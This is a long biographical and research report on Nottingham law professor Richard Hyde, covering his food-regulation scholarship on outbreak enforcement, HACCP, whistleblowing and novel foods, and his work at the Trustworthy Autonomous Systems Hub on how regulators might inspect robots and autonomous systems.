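# Richard Hyde, Nottingham law professor: from food regulation to autonomous systems

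## Who is Richard Hyde, and what posts has Hyde held?

Richard Hyde is Professor of Law, Regulation and Governance at the University of Nottingham in England, where he has worked since January 2013. Before that he was a solicitor whose specialities included food companies' packaging, advertising and hygiene. As an academic he first studied how public authorities respond when food makes people ill. More recently he has written with engineers and computer scientists about robots and self-driving vehicles. His university staff biography, *Richard Hyde*, lists his expertise as regulation and governance, "particularly the regulation of food and technology".

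Hyde, a food lawyer, also works on robots because his subject is regulation as much as food. Regulation means setting rules to steer conduct, checking that people follow them, and making sure that they do. It includes hygiene statutes, inspectors' visits, and codes of practice that an industry writes for itself. Picciotto (2017) writes in *Regulation* that the concept needs a wider view of what counts as a norm than law as command. Someone who studies regulation in this wide sense can ask much the same questions about a restaurant kitchen and a driverless car, such as who writes the rules and how anyone would discover a breach.

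Autonomous systems take in information about their surroundings, learn, adapt and make decisions with little or no human control, according to *Nottingham experts join drive to establish Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a news item from Horizon, a digital research institute at the university. Self-driving cars, drones and robots are examples, and so is some software. Derek McAuley, who led the Nottingham side of the Hub, gave the example of automated credit scoring.

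Hyde is a co-investigator at the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, which the universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London run together. In February 2021 he described the lawyer's task to Sean Riley, host of the Hub's podcast, in the episode *Legal and Ethical Problems with AI*. Hyde said the law should stop these systems from injuring people, costing them money or misleading them. He said it should also let the public benefit from autonomous systems, which will not happen if they get such a bad reputation that nobody adopts them.

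Hyde's profiles differ in how much they present him as a technology lawyer. The staff biography is mostly about food and omits the TAS Hub. His role there is recorded in Ramchurn, McAuley and colleagues' *Response to the Law Commissions' Consultation Paper Automated Vehicle*, a submission to the official law reform bodies on which Hyde was the corresponding author. REGALS's *Team*, the staff page of a research project that joins computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, lists him as an adviser who specialises in the legal regulation of new technologies. FinTech Global's speaker biography emphasises how regulators can use technology. These accounts are consistent with one another, and each suits its audience, but the staff biography seems to have been updated only in parts. It still presents a virtual reality game about food hygiene as current, though Hyde and colleagues had presented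 a game of that kind at a conference in November 2020, according to the University of Nottingham's *Professor RICHARD HYDE's Outputs*.

A different Richard Hyde joined the Social Market Foundation (SMF), a British think tank, as a senior researcher in August 2019, according to SMF's *Richard Hyde*. He had previously covered the regulation of small businesses for the Federation of Small Businesses, so a search for "Richard Hyde" and "regulation" brings up both men.

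### Legal practice

Hyde took his first law degree, an LLB with honours, at Durham University. He then practised at the law firm Browne Jacobson, specialising in risk and regulation and acting for large businesses and public authorities. During his training contract, the supervised period of work through which solicitors qualified, he also spent time in property and in corporate and commercial litigation. He is now a non-practising solicitor, who holds the qualification but does not take clients.

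Much of Hyde's practice was advising companies before anything had gone wrong. A company about to launch a food product would want to know whether the product's name, packaging, label and advertising complied with the law, and Hyde's job was to reduce the risk that a regulator would later object. Changing a label costs much less at the design stage than once the product is in the shops.

Hyde spent some of this time reviewing advertisements. He told Riley that his job had been "looking at advertisements and figuring out whether they were legal or not", and that he had been desperate to find an autonomous system to do it for him. He had to judge whether a client could run an advert during *Coronation Street*, a popular television soap, without being reprimanded. This meant repeatedly comparing text or film with a body of rules. He told the story on a podcast about AI nearly two decades or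 more later, so it is weak evidence of an early research interest in autonomous systems.

In the other part of his practice, Hyde represented clients who were already facing a regulator's investigation or enforcement. Enforcement, in the sense that matters for his later research, is formal action against someone who has broken a regulatory rule, such as serving a notice on a business or prosecuting it. It is only one part of regulation. An inspector who points out a dirty worktop and comes back a week later to check it is regulating the business, but has not yet taken enforcement action. The difference matters to a lawyer defending the business, because a prosecutor needs evidence that will stand up in court and an inspector giving advice does not.

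He also advised businesses on licensing and had some experience of environmental law, health and safety and trading standards. While at the firm, he went on secondment to a local authority to help it implement the Licensing Act 2003, which moved the licensing of alcohol sales in England and Wales from magistrates to local councils.

The university's biography doesn't give years for Hyde's Durham degree or time at Browne Jacobson. But the secondment cannot have been before 2003, and in 2021 Hyde described being in practice "20 odd years ago". Taken loosely, these suggest that Hyde was in practice in the early or middle 2000s.

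### Two master's degrees, a doctorate and Northumbria

Hyde has an LLM in International Criminal Justice and Armed Conflict and an MA in Socio-Legal and Criminological Research Methods, both from Nottingham. The LLM's subject has no obvious bearing on anything he has published since, but the MA fits his later work much better. Socio-legal researchers study what people do with the law as well as what the law provides, using interviews and observation alongside statutes and cases. Hyde later did this kind of research within local authorities, on the environmental health officers who inspect food businesses and investigate outbreaks.

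His PhD, also from Nottingham, was about protecting consumers when food makes people ill. The Economic and Social Research Council, which distributes public money for social science in the UK, paid for it. In his book on the subject, *Regulating Food-Borne Illness*, published by Hart in August 2015, Hyde found that officials choose their investigative steps to bring an outbreak under control, which somewhat reduces the chance of enforcement afterwards.

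According to the university's profiles, Hyde practised as a solicitor and was a lecturer at Northumbria University, in Newcastle, before his Nottingham appointment. His work defending food companies may have led to his doctoral research on the officials on the other side, but that is an inference from the order of events. The profiles give no reason for his change of career.

### Posts at Nottingham

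Hyde became an Assistant Professor at Nottingham's School of Law in January 2013 and an Associate Professor in August 2016. He has been a Professor there since August 2019.

A year after that promotion, Hyde became Deputy Head of School, responsible for education and student experience, and he held the post from August 2020 to July 2023. The interview with Riley took place in this period, so Hyde did his early work for the TAS Hub alongside a substantial management job.

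Hyde may well be a deputy head of school again. The December 2025 version of his staff biography lists him as Co-Director of Undergraduate Studies, but a University of Nottingham staff list from March 2026 places him under "Deputy Head of School", alongside Peter Cartwright and Marc Moore. The staff list is newer and probably the better guide, though it doesn't include a start date or the duties of the post.

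Hyde also belongs to the university's Commercial Law Centre and to the leadership team of Future Food, a research programme that spans departments. He worked with computer scientists, engineers, political scientists and bioscientists on his projects there, according to the University of Nottingham's *Professor Richard Hyde*. One project used a card game to explore the ethical dilemmas of food research.

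### Negligence, product liability and a practitioners' handbook

Regulation usually involves a public authority and a business. Hyde also works on civil liability, in which an injured person sues whoever is responsible. Two branches of civil liability recur in the writing on robots and vehicles.

Negligence is civil liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard it required, and caused damage as a result. That standard is well short of perfection. In the conversation with Riley, Hyde gave the example of a motorist, whom the law requires to be reasonably careful and skilled. Even a driver like that sometimes makes mistakes, so an accident alone does not prove negligence.

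Product liability is civil liability for harm caused by a defective product. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the main UK product liability statute for consumers, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective, broadly, if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

Suppose a shopper cuts her mouth on glass in a jar of pasta sauce. If she sues the manufacturer in negligence, she must show that someone at the factory failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by ignoring a broken bottle on the line. If she sues under the 1987 Act, the factory's conduct matters much less, because a jar of sauce with glass in it is plainly not as safe as she was entitled to expect. The local authority may inspect the factory even if no one has been hurt, and may prosecute even if she doesn't sue.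 If a robot arm strikes a worker, all of these routes may still be open in principle, but it is much harder to say what "reasonable care" or "defect" should mean for a machine that chooses its own movements.

Hyde's main contribution on the civil side is as an editor of *Charlesworth & Percy on Negligence*, a reference work that barristers, solicitors and judges consult. He is named on the fourteenth edition (Walton, Armitage and colleagues, 2018) and the sixteenth (Armitage, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which runs to 1,543 pages. Most of the sixteenth edition concerns duties and standards of care, but the chapter on products is in a separate part on absolute or strict liability, with chapters on animals and on dangerous things that escape from land.

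The Law Gazette's *'Must-have' guide through the negligence maze* gave the book's fifteenth edition five stars and called it the best available source for a busy lawyer in the field. Hyde's editorship shows a working command of ordinary accident law, separate from his work on food and computers. He has also written on liability under his own name, in a 2016 article on whether the police should pay damages when their failures contribute to someone's injury.

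### Teaching, outreach and television

Hyde teaches undergraduates contract law, consumer protection and tort (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence), and teaches master's students international consumer protection. He also teaches food regulation in Biosciences. He is a Fellow of the Higher Education Academy, a professional recognition for university teachers.

In 2015 the University of Nottingham gave Hyde a Dearing Award, an internal teaching prize for improving students' learning. The university has run the scheme since 1999 and picks the winners by competition, according to *Congratulations Dr Kyle Galloway*, its notice about a chemist who won in the same year. The award doesn't reflect how other scholars rate Hyde's research.

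He is also academic director of Nottingham's part in Pathways to Law, a scheme that encourages sixth-form students, mostly aged sixteen to eighteen, to consider a legal career. The Sutton Trust and the Legal Education Foundation fund the scheme. According to the University of Warwick, which also takes part, a typical programme includes taster lectures, talks by solicitors and barristers, help with university applications and the chance to apply for work experience.

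The public is most likely to know Hyde from television. The University of Nottingham lists five programmes on which he has talked about food law: *Supershoppers*, *Food Detectives*, *Rip-off Britain*, *Tricks of the Restaurant Trade* and *Supermarket Shopping Secrets*. He has also trained small and medium-sized businesses, and in 2018 he wrote for a university blog about what Brexit would mean for food companies and about the privacy notices that new data protection rules required.

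In March 2020, Sayers (2020) announced a public lecture by Hyde on food sold through online platforms. The lecture was to consider how the detailed rules for offline sellers should apply online, including whether online sellers should have to disclose allergens. On 18 March 2025, Hyde took part in a session on labels, consumer health and product reformulation at a food trade event, according to IFE's *Richard Hyde*.

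## What did Hyde find about how food regulators work?

Regulators need different evidence to stop an outbreak of food poisoning than to punish whoever caused it. Hyde's doctoral research and *Regulating Food-Borne Illness*, which he based on interviews and documents, centre on this difference. His later studies, mostly with co-authors, deal with what happens before anyone falls ill: how businesses control their own hazards, whether workers report bad practice, and which new foods may go on sale.

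### Investigation, control and enforcement

Hyde says officers have up to three tasks when food makes people ill. They investigate to find the source, act to prevent further cases, and, once the illness is under control, may take enforcement action against those responsible. The second and third tasks depend on the first, because officers don't know which food to take off the shelves or whom to prosecute until they find the source.

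Hyde sorts the powers to control an outbreak by what they act on: products, premises and processes, people, or the environment. He counts only two enforcement powers, prosecution and the formal caution, in which an offender admits the offence and accepts an official warning instead of a trial. He classes improvement notices, which order a business to put something right, as advice. This narrow definition of enforcement affects how to read his main finding, because if officers shut a kitchen without prosecuting or formally cautioning anyone, Hyde counts that as control without enforcement.

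Hyde found that officers first gather the information they need to control an outbreak, which somewhat hinders later enforcement. That priority seems reasonable while people are still falling ill.

The following outbreak is invented for this report, but Hyde examines its steps in the book. Eighty guests eat at a hotel wedding on a Saturday. The next week a laboratory finds *Campylobacter*, a bacterium common in raw poultry, in a sample from one of them and notifies the council. An environmental health officer first writes a case definition, which counts any guest with diarrhoea or vomiting within seven days of the meal as part of the outbreak. She then gets the guest list from the couple and asks everyone what they ate, including the guests who stayed well, so that she can compare them with those who fell ill.

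Thirty guests meet the definition. Of the 40 who ate the chicken liver pâté, 27 fell ill, compared with 3 of the 40 who didn't eat it. Pâté eaters were nine times as likely to be ill, and no other dish shows as large a difference. The officer drives to the hotel and asks the chef how he makes the pâté. He tells her he likes the livers pink and never checks their temperature. She has the hotel stop serving the pâté, throw out the remaining livers and scrub the kitchen, and nobody else falls ill.

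Some weeks later the council's lawyer opens the file. There is no pâté left to test, and the hotel cleaned the kitchen before anyone took swabs. The chef's remark is the most damaging evidence, but the officer had not first cautioned him that he need not answer and that a court may hear what he says, so a judge might well exclude the remark. The guests' answers link the illness to the pâté, but they don't show what the hotel did wrong, and the defence will ask about the three people who fell ill without eating it. The hotel may also argue that it took all reasonable precautions, and produce tidy temperature records. The officer had ample evidence for taking the pâté off the menu, but the lawyer may still advise against prosecuting.

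The officer could have avoided some of this by sealing a few livers in a bag for the laboratory, which would have taken almost no effort. Cautioning the chef was a harder choice, because it might have silenced him when she most needed him to talk. Hyde considers ways to make successful enforcement easier, but the title of his penultimate chapter refers to "The (Im)Possibility of Investigation, Control and Enforcement", which doesn't suggest that he expected an easy fix. His interviews and documents are good evidence of how officers choose their steps, but weaker evidence of how many prosecutions fail as a result.

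### Do written safety plans work?

Prevention matters more if prosecution is so difficult. The main preventive tool in food law is HACCP, short for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A business using it works out what could go wrong and finds the points in production where it can control the danger, such as cooking or chilling. It sets a limit for each point, monitors whether the limit is met, and decides in advance what to do if it isn't. It also keeps records and checks that the system works. The American food company Pillsbury developed HACCP in the 1960s to make safe food for NASA's astronauts, because testing the finished product could not guarantee safety.

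*One HACCP, Two Approaches* (2014), by Hyde, Hoflund and Pautz, compared the use of HACCP in the European Union and the United States. EU law required every food business to have procedures based on HACCP, except in primary production, which broadly means farming, fishing and hunting. American regulators required it only for juice, meat and seafood, though many large firms had adopted it by choice. Between January 2010 and March 2012, the researchers carried out 32 interviews, 18 in the US and 14 in the EU, with enforcement officers, policymakers, academics, and consultants and staff of food businesses. They asked the first interviewees to suggest others.

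People on both sides of the Atlantic liked HACCP and thought it suited big manufacturers best. A factory that makes the same pie all day can write one plan and spread the cost over a huge number of pies, but a small restaurant can't. One European chef changed his menu daily depending on what fresh produce he could get, but the council officers who helped him before he opened had advised a separate plan for each dish. A consultant hygienist said it was impossible to implement HACCP properly in catering.

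A British enforcement officer, replying to a government consultation, doubted that small firms had a real grievance. The officer pointed out that the law requires only procedures based on HACCP principles, with paperwork in proportion to the business. Hyde and colleagues thought this overlooked how owners see the rules. Many owners believe that there is a right plan and a wrong one, and that writing the right one takes expertise they don't have.

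Small businesses ask regulators to tell them what to do, and regulators do. The UK's Food Standards Agency publishes a ready-made pack, *Safer Food, Better Business*. In the Netherlands, a business that follows an approved industry guide meets its legal duty to have a plan. Inspectors then come to expect what is in the guidance and advise firms to change plans that differ from it. The article's most interesting argument is that a system meant to make each business think about its own risks becomes, without anyone intending it, a set of fixed instructions written by regulators instead of politicians.

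Inspectors have their own reasons to prefer a standard plan. They can easily act against a business that has no plan, but judging whether an unusual plan is adequate takes time because they have to understand the business in detail. The plan may also differ from what happens in the kitchen. Interviewees worried that staff could fill in the daily safety diary on the wrong day. After an outbreak of *E. coli* O157 in South Wales in 2005, in which a child died, the public inquiry under Hugh Pennington wanted inspectors to pick one or more control points and examine in detail how the business carried them out, which inspectors had not generally done before.

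Fourteen interviews are few for the whole EU. The study measured opinions of HACCP and had no data on illness, so it can't show whether compulsory plans make food safer, and Hyde and his colleagues called for research on effectiveness. The American half is also out of date, because rules the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2015 made hazard analysis compulsory for most food factories.

Hyde has also worked on the national food hygiene rating scheme, known as "scores on the doors". According to the University of Nottingham, that project examined how the ratings influence dealings between officers and businesses during routine inspections.

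### What happens when workers report their employers?

People who work in a kitchen see what happens there between inspections. Savage and Hyde (2014) argue in *The Response to Whistleblowing by Regulators* that regulators should treat workers as a source of information they cannot get any other way. They suggest that the South Wales outbreak might not have happened if workers at the meat business involved had spoken out about how it handled raw and cooked meat. Ashley Savage taught law at Northumbria University, where Hyde had been a lecturer.

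The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 lets workers sue an employer who punishes them for reporting wrongdoing. Workers qualify for protection most easily if they report to their employer. The tests are slightly stricter if they report to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official list, and much stricter if they go to a newspaper. Workers therefore need to know which regulators are on the list and what each one covers, because they may lose protection if they pick the wrong one.

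Savage and Hyde used freedom of information requests to find out what regulators did with these reports. They asked the 48 national regulators then on the list about disclosures between 2005 and 2010, and asked 408 local authorities about food law only. They had first asked the councils a general question, but councils tended to reply that answering would cost more than the legal limit. Twenty-five national regulators and about half the councils supplied data. Some of the larger bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive, refused because of the cost.

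Sixteen of the 25 national regulators had received disclosures. The totals ranged from 2 at the Scottish Information Commissioner to 3,157 at the Pensions Regulator, though the Pensions Regulator also counted reports that professionals had a legal duty to make. The number at the Food Standards Agency rose from 3 in 2007 to 52 in 2011. Councils, which do most of the food inspection, each received just over one a year on average.

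It seems unlikely that there was so little to report, since Savage and Hyde note that the Food Standards Agency recorded 7,037 food incidents between 2007 and 2011. Some firms may have dealt with problems internally, and some workers may have kept quiet. Others reported to the wrong body, as around 80% of the disclosures that reached the agency were for a council to deal with. Some councils could not have counted the disclosures they received because they logged workers' reports together with customers' complaints, as one Welsh authority did by filing them all as "Service Requests".

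Treating a worker's tip-off like a customer's complaint can expose the worker. An officer can go straight to a dirty fridge after a customer complains about it, but if the officer does the same after a cook complains, the owner may guess who reported it. Savage and Hyde therefore want officers to inspect the whole business, or at least the whole area concerned, after a tip-off from inside. They also criticise one council for refusing to consider any anonymous report, since it could not know what information it was ignoring.

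When councils acted on a disclosure, they usually did so informally. One council wrote that it had "investigated and dealt with informally" every food disclosure it received, and other councils issued improvement notices or emergency prohibition orders in only a handful of cases. Savage and Hyde don't regard this as a failure. A worker who reports a hazard usually wants it fixed, and persuading the owner to fix it costs the council less than going to court.

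They end with seven changes to practice:

- Put clear instructions for whistleblowers on the regulator's website, ideally linked from the home page.
- Consider a shared definition of whistleblowing.
- Rewrite official guidance, such as the code that governs food inspection, to separate whistleblowers from complaining customers.
- Investigate broadly enough to hide the source.
- Accept anonymous reports, and train staff to draw out the details.
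- Record and analyse disclosures, in a common format where regulators share them.
- Follow up any report passed to another body, and tell the whistleblower what happened.

They thought a new whistleblowing agency would be valuable but saw little prospect of one at a time of spending cuts.

The National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, quoted the article in its 2015 report *The role of prescribed persons*. It cited the article on how unclear the official list is, how hard it is to find instructions on regulators' websites, and how regulators can combine reports to build up a picture of a business. The auditors recommended that regulators publish more about their procedures and explain their powers and remit, which is close to Savage and Hyde's first proposal. The article supported the auditors' conclusions, but there is no sign that it led to them. The auditors had plenty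 of their own evidence from studying five prescribed bodies and surveying 190 of those bodies' staff, of whom only 42% had heard the term "prescribed person". Savage and Hyde had also praised the audit office's website as a good example for other regulators.

A few weeks after the audit report, the government issued guidance for prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing* (2015). In April 2017 it added advice on a new duty to report each year on disclosures received. Protect, the UK's whistleblowing charity, has since found that regulators still handle whistleblowers inconsistently, and complains that nobody enforces the reporting duty. Savage and Hyde later used freedom of information requests again, for a chapter on whistleblowing during Covid-19 in a collection introduced by Kierans, Lewis and Vandekerckhove. *Coming together to combat food fraud* (Hyde and Savage, 2018) examines the networks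 through which EU regulators cooperate to tackle fraud.

### Who decides which new foods may go on sale?

A "novel food" in EU law is one that people in the EU did not eat to any significant degree before 15 May 1997, when the first regulation on the subject took effect. The category includes laboratory products and foods long eaten elsewhere, such as chia seeds. The regulation was meant to keep unsafe products out and let safe ones circulate throughout the single market. In *European Novel Foods Policy at a Critical Juncture* (2017), Hyde, Hartley and Millar used the EU's own records to assess the regulation and concluded that it had achieved neither aim.

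In early 2014, the researchers collected data on 145 full applications for approval, 296 applications under a simplified procedure for products "substantially equivalent" to something already on sale, and 215 alerts that national authorities had sent about unapproved novel foods on the market.

A full application began with one member state, which had 90 days to assess the applicant's scientific dossier. The European Commission then circulated it to the other members, which had 60 days to object. An objection could send the dossier to the European Food Safety Authority for another assessment, followed by a vote of the member states. Approval took an average of 1,194 days, or more than three years, and ranged from 267 to 3,523 days. These figures cover only the approved foods. The authorities approved 67 applications and refused 6, applicants withdrew 23, and another 41 were still undecided.

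The first company to seek approval for a product had to fund the safety studies but gained no exclusive rights, so a competitor could then use the simplified procedure at a fraction of the cost. One company withdrew its application for echium oil, a plant oil, after assessors asked for an expensive study on human volunteers. The simplified procedure also did little to encourage innovation, since three products (argan oil, noni and sterol esters) accounted for 226 of the 296 applications.

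The evidence on market access is strong, but the evidence that the policy failed to protect consumers is weaker. For the latter, Hyde and colleagues rely on the 215 alerts, 72% of which concerned dietetic foods, supplements and fortified foods. The alerts show that businesses were selling products without approval, and are evidence that this was widespread, but they don't establish that anyone was harmed. Each alert also records an authority catching an unapproved product, several may concern the same product, and some involved foods such as noni that later gained approval or could have done.

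The study also supported moving decisions from national authorities to the EU. Only 12 of the 28 member states had received any full applications, and the UK had received 39 of the 145. Just 52 came from businesses applying to the authority in their own country. A few national authorities were handling applications for the whole EU, and the busiest, the UK's, was about to leave the system because of Brexit.

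The EU had already chosen to centralise. Under a replacement regulation, which has applied since January 2018, the Commission handles all applications and the European Food Safety Authority assesses safety, according to the Finnish Food Authority's *Novel food regulation*. Traditional foods from outside the EU have a simpler route. Hyde and colleagues reported that the new timetable was meant to cut approval time to 18 months, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In November 2025, NutraIngredients' *Supplements 101*, a trade press guide, cited a recent report of an average wait of more than two and a half years.

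## How did Hyde's work move from food to autonomous systems?

Hyde began working with computer scientists while he was still writing mainly about food, and he has continued his food work since. His earliest documented technology project is a virtual reality game from 2017, the same year as the novel foods article. By February 2021 he was discussing robot chefs on a podcast. He didn't explain there how he came to the subject, so the best evidence is the dates of profiles, announcements and papers.

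### Two research programmes and a burger game

In June 2017 the University of Nottingham announced six "Beacons of Excellence", cross-departmental research groups on which it planned to spend more than £200 million (*£200m investment to solve global challenges*). Hyde worked in Future Food and Smart Products. Smart Products seems to have begun as Smart Industrial Systems. When introducing Smart Industrial Systems, the University of Nottingham (2017) forecast that manufacturing and online services would converge and that smart factories would make highly personalised goods.

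Hyde's University of Nottingham profile for Smart Products lists his interests as the regulation of technologies and how regulation could make smarter manufacturing possible. The profile is undated, but it gives his title as associate professor, a post he held until August 2019. If the title was current, he had these interests at least a year before the TAS Hub opened.

According to the same profile, he was helping to develop "digital-food hybrid products" and looking at how regulatory requirements affect them. It gives no examples, but one might be a breakfast cereal that a factory mixes to order from data on a customer's phone. Food law requires a packet to list its ingredients and point out the allergens, which is much harder when every packet is different. The company would also be handling health data. A food lawyer on such a project would run into questions about software, and that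 may be how Hyde's interest grew, though this is a guess.

Nottingham's schools of law, politics and computer science collaborated on the virtual reality game *The Corrupt Kitchen*. The player is the chef at a burger restaurant called the Paradise Café and has ten minutes to make as much money as possible, according to Medical Xpress' *Virtual reality burger game tests the appetite for playing by the rules* (2018). The queue never ends. The player can stop to mop the floor or carry on cooking, and can hire an illegal worker or bribe the health inspector. In a version that Moran (2017) described, a second player played the inspector.

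The designers put the sink a walk away from the fridge so that washing your hands takes time. Moran (2018) explained that the program marks the player's hands as dirty whenever they handle raw meat, records every object they touch afterwards, and uses the record to work out how much food poisoning they might have caused. An officer visiting a real kitchen normally has no such record.

Hyde argued for the game in an article for The Conversation, *How virtual reality training could reduce your chance of food poisoning*, which The Next Web republished as *Can VR help us avoid food poisoning?* (2018). He wrote that trainees could make mistakes safely, see their virtual customers fall ill, and go over a recording with a trainer. He admitted that they would first have to learn the equipment and that some might get motion sickness. His main evidence is weak support for a claim about kitchens, because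 it comes from training lorry drivers. The US Postal Service had trained its drivers in virtual reality and, he wrote, reduced accidents involving its employees by 7%.

For *Now Wash Your Hands* (2020), Flintham, Hyde and colleagues interviewed nineteen players who prepared food professionally. They differed over how closely the game matched their own work, and their attitudes ranged from treating the rules as something to exploit to serious concern. The interviews are decent evidence that the game gets people to reflect on hygiene law, but they can't show whether anyone washed their hands more often at work.

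*The Corrupt Kitchen* uses technology to help people obey existing rules. Hyde's lecture on online food sales, which Sayers announced in March 2020, was closer to writing rules for a technology. Sayers put the global market for food sold through online platforms at €83 billion, growing by 3.5% a year. Hyde was to ask whether someone selling food from home should have to meet the hygiene standards of a commercial kitchen, and whether regulatory policy had to change. A website that takes orders for a home cook need not be an autonomous system, so the lecture was at most a step in that direction.

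### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

In June 2020 the University of Southampton announced the Hub that Hyde would join (*Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, was putting £33 million into a programme on autonomous systems, and Horizon gave the Hub's share as £12 million. *Selected projects*, a web page by the Hub researcher Schneiders, gives £14,069,722, which may include money that UKRI added later.

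The Hub started in September 2020. Its purpose was to do research, train people, and work with the public, industry and government, according to the University of Nottingham's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS)*. The university lists the Hub among its Smart Products projects, and Hyde already belonged to Smart Products. This is the nearest thing to a documented link between his food technology work and the Hub, but it doesn't prove that he joined the Hub because of it.

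The Hub was also to coordinate separate research groups called nodes. The plan was for seven, but UKRI funded six, according to UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*:

| Node | Lead university |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh |
| Resilience | York |
| Trust | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Leicester |
| Security | Lancaster |

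Hyde's own subject, regulation, therefore had a node of its own at Edinburgh, while he worked at the Hub.

A co-investigator, which UKRI now calls a "project co-lead", helps the holder of a research grant manage the project. Hyde was one of several at Nottingham. The others included Gary Burnett, who studies how people use vehicles, and Murray Goulden, according to the University of Nottingham's *Murray Goulden Co-I on newly announced Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* (2020). Sarvapali Ramchurn of Southampton directed the Hub and Derek McAuley was deputy director, so Hyde had a share in running it but was not in charge.

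Hyde published with colleagues at the UKRI TAS Hub. The University of Southampton's project page for the Hub lists a 2021 report by Hyde, Ramchurn, McAuley and three others among its outputs, and a later version of the page adds a 2025 article in *Transport Reviews*. But Hyde was not an author of the Hub's 2023 response to the government's proposals on AI regulation, or a listed speaker in the programme for its *TAS Showcase 2024*, a two-day event in London with a session on governance and regulation.

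The wider programme was ending by the time of that event. The Bristol group published a farewell blog post, UKRI TAS Node in Functionality's *Thanks and goodbye*, and Lancaster's published its final report, UKRI TAS Node in Security's *TAS-S Final Report* (2024), covering 2020 to 2024. Ramchurn became chief executive of Responsible AI UK, a newer UKRI programme, though its *RAi Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) still described him as the Hub's director. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on lessons from the TAS programme. The Hub seems to have wound down gradually while its director and some of its work moved to Responsible AI UK.

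### How would an inspector check a robot?

Riley recorded the podcast interview on 18 February 2021, about five months after the Hub started. Much of it is about law and technology in general, and about how carefully a self-driving car should drive. Riley brought up food, admitting that he was trying to "crowbar" it in, but Hyde answered with his own examples, which explicitly connect food inspection with autonomous systems.

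Hyde started with robot vacuum cleaners in food factories. An officer checking a factory's cleaning used to see a signed sheet saying that somebody had cleaned at two o'clock on Tuesday. A robot stores data on where it cleaned, how often, and possibly what it picked up, and the officer can compare this with the sheet. People Hyde interviewed for the HACCP study had worried about staff filling in the safety diary on the wrong day, which is harder to do with a log that a machine writes as it works. The log has limits that Hyde didn't discuss. A robot can pass over a patch of floor and leave it dirty, and the business under inspection controls the data.

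Cameras and sensors could cover more of the factory. Software might detect on video that a worker wasn't wearing gloves, so that the manager could test the food from that production line. A sensor could record when someone turned on a tap, though this wouldn't prove that they washed their hands. Hyde also thought that cheap sensors could detect horse meat in a lasagne and replace some of the tests that destroy the food.

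Hyde's 2015 book says that officers trying to stop an outbreak don't collect the evidence they need for a prosecution. Records like these might help, because the machines would have stored some of that evidence before anyone fell ill. Hyde didn't make that connection for Riley, but he did say that autonomous systems could change enforcement in food and beyond. His other example was health and safety, where an inspector could go back through the data from the moment of an accident. He said the Health and Safety Executive can only visit after an accident, but it also inspects workplaces where nobody has been hurt.

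Hyde imagined a harder case, a robot chef that can cook 6,000 recipes and eight things at a time, and asked how a regulator could tell whether it was complying with hygiene law. Suppose its makers train it on recordings of top pizza chefs, some of whom don't wash their hands between ingredients. If nothing in the recordings marks this as a mistake, the robot may learn to skip the washing as part of making a good pizza. Nobody would have chosen this behavior, and an inspector might find no line of code responsible for it. A human chef can tell an officer that he likes his livers pink, but with the robot, the officer would have to examine the training data or test how the machine behaves.

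Hyde asked whether regulators could go through lines of data like that, and expected them to need different skills as kitchens became more autonomous. Later evidence supports him. *AI regulation*, the UKRI TAS Hub's response to the government, says that regulators at a workshop the Hub held in May 2023 reported a shortage of technical experts on AI. The Hub urged the government to help regulators recruit such experts and train existing staff. A council's food team is unlikely to have more of these experts than a national regulator.

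A food business may also have good reason to resist. Hyde said that if he ran one, he might not want so much data leaving his factory or kitchen, because sensors record all the time, whereas an inspector visits only occasionally. A camera that checks whether workers are wearing gloves also films those workers all day. Hyde accepted that there were privacy concerns and thought they had to be balanced against health and safety.

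On balance Hyde favoured openness, partly because many people were by then ordering restaurant food to eat at home and couldn't see into the kitchen. He was less sure that shoppers would want to know how often a factory cleaned while making their baked beans. He didn't say who should see the data or how long a business should keep it. Workers being filmed would probably want to know both before agreeing that the balance was fair.

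### Soft law, design rules and translation

Hyde argues for soft law (guidance, codes and standards that shape conduct without being statute) because Parliament usually works slowly. He told Riley that work on the law behind the UK's rules on misleading advertising began in 1992, when hardly anyone used the internet, and that the rules arrived in 2008, when people shopped quite differently. Waiting to see how a technology turns out also causes problems, as it did with social media, because people's habits have set by the time regulation arrives. Another of his examples, that there was no speed limit until the 1930s, is wrong, because Parliament limited the speed of road locomotives in 1865 and set a 20 mph limit for cars in 1903.

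An expert body or an industry can write a code faster than Parliament can pass an act, and can revise it more easily. It can also write the code as design rules. Hyde gave the example of "dark patterns", website features that push people into bad decisions. A statute might ban unfair practices and leave a web designer to work out what that means for a cancel button, while a design rule could require the cancel button to be as easy to find as the sign-up button.

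Hyde was uneasy about who would write these rules. People who write a code tend to know the field and want it to move forward, so he thought others should be there to ask whether it was moving in the right direction. He saw the Hub as a place where that happened. Riley objected more bluntly that it was hard to see how signing up to an industry code would be enough for drones or vehicles that can kill. But Riley went straight on to his question about food, and Hyde never answered the objection. He should have, because the power to tighten a code quickly also lets an industry weaken it quickly.

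Someone has to put the law into terms that an engineer can use, whoever writes the rules. Hyde called this "translation" and saw it as a job for people who know something about both law and technology. He agreed with Riley that writing law is a little like writing code, and that its bugs often appear only after the law comes into force. But a legal rule gets its meaning from years of court decisions, other statutes and human judgement, so a lawyer can't easily reduce it to a single command.

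A translator might therefore write guidelines for designers, help express a rule in code, or work out what training data a system would need to learn the law. Hyde valued the Hub because it let him talk to people who were thinking 10, 15 or 20 years ahead, while there was still time for this work. He didn't apply the idea to the robot chef, but his pizza example suggests that the lawyer would tell the engineers which hygiene rules matter, and they would train the robot on chefs who wash their hands.

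## What have Hyde and co-authors argued about robots and self-driving vehicles?

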